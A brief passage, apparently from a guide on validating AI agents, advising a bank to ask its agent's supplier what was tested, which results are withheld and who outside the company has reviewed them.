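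The mule bank could ask its agent's supplier for a similar table. A supplier that won't show its test cases can still list what it tested, which results it is withholding and who outside the company has seen those results. If no outsider has seen them, the validator should give the supplier's claims about the agent no more weight than statements the agent generates about itself.
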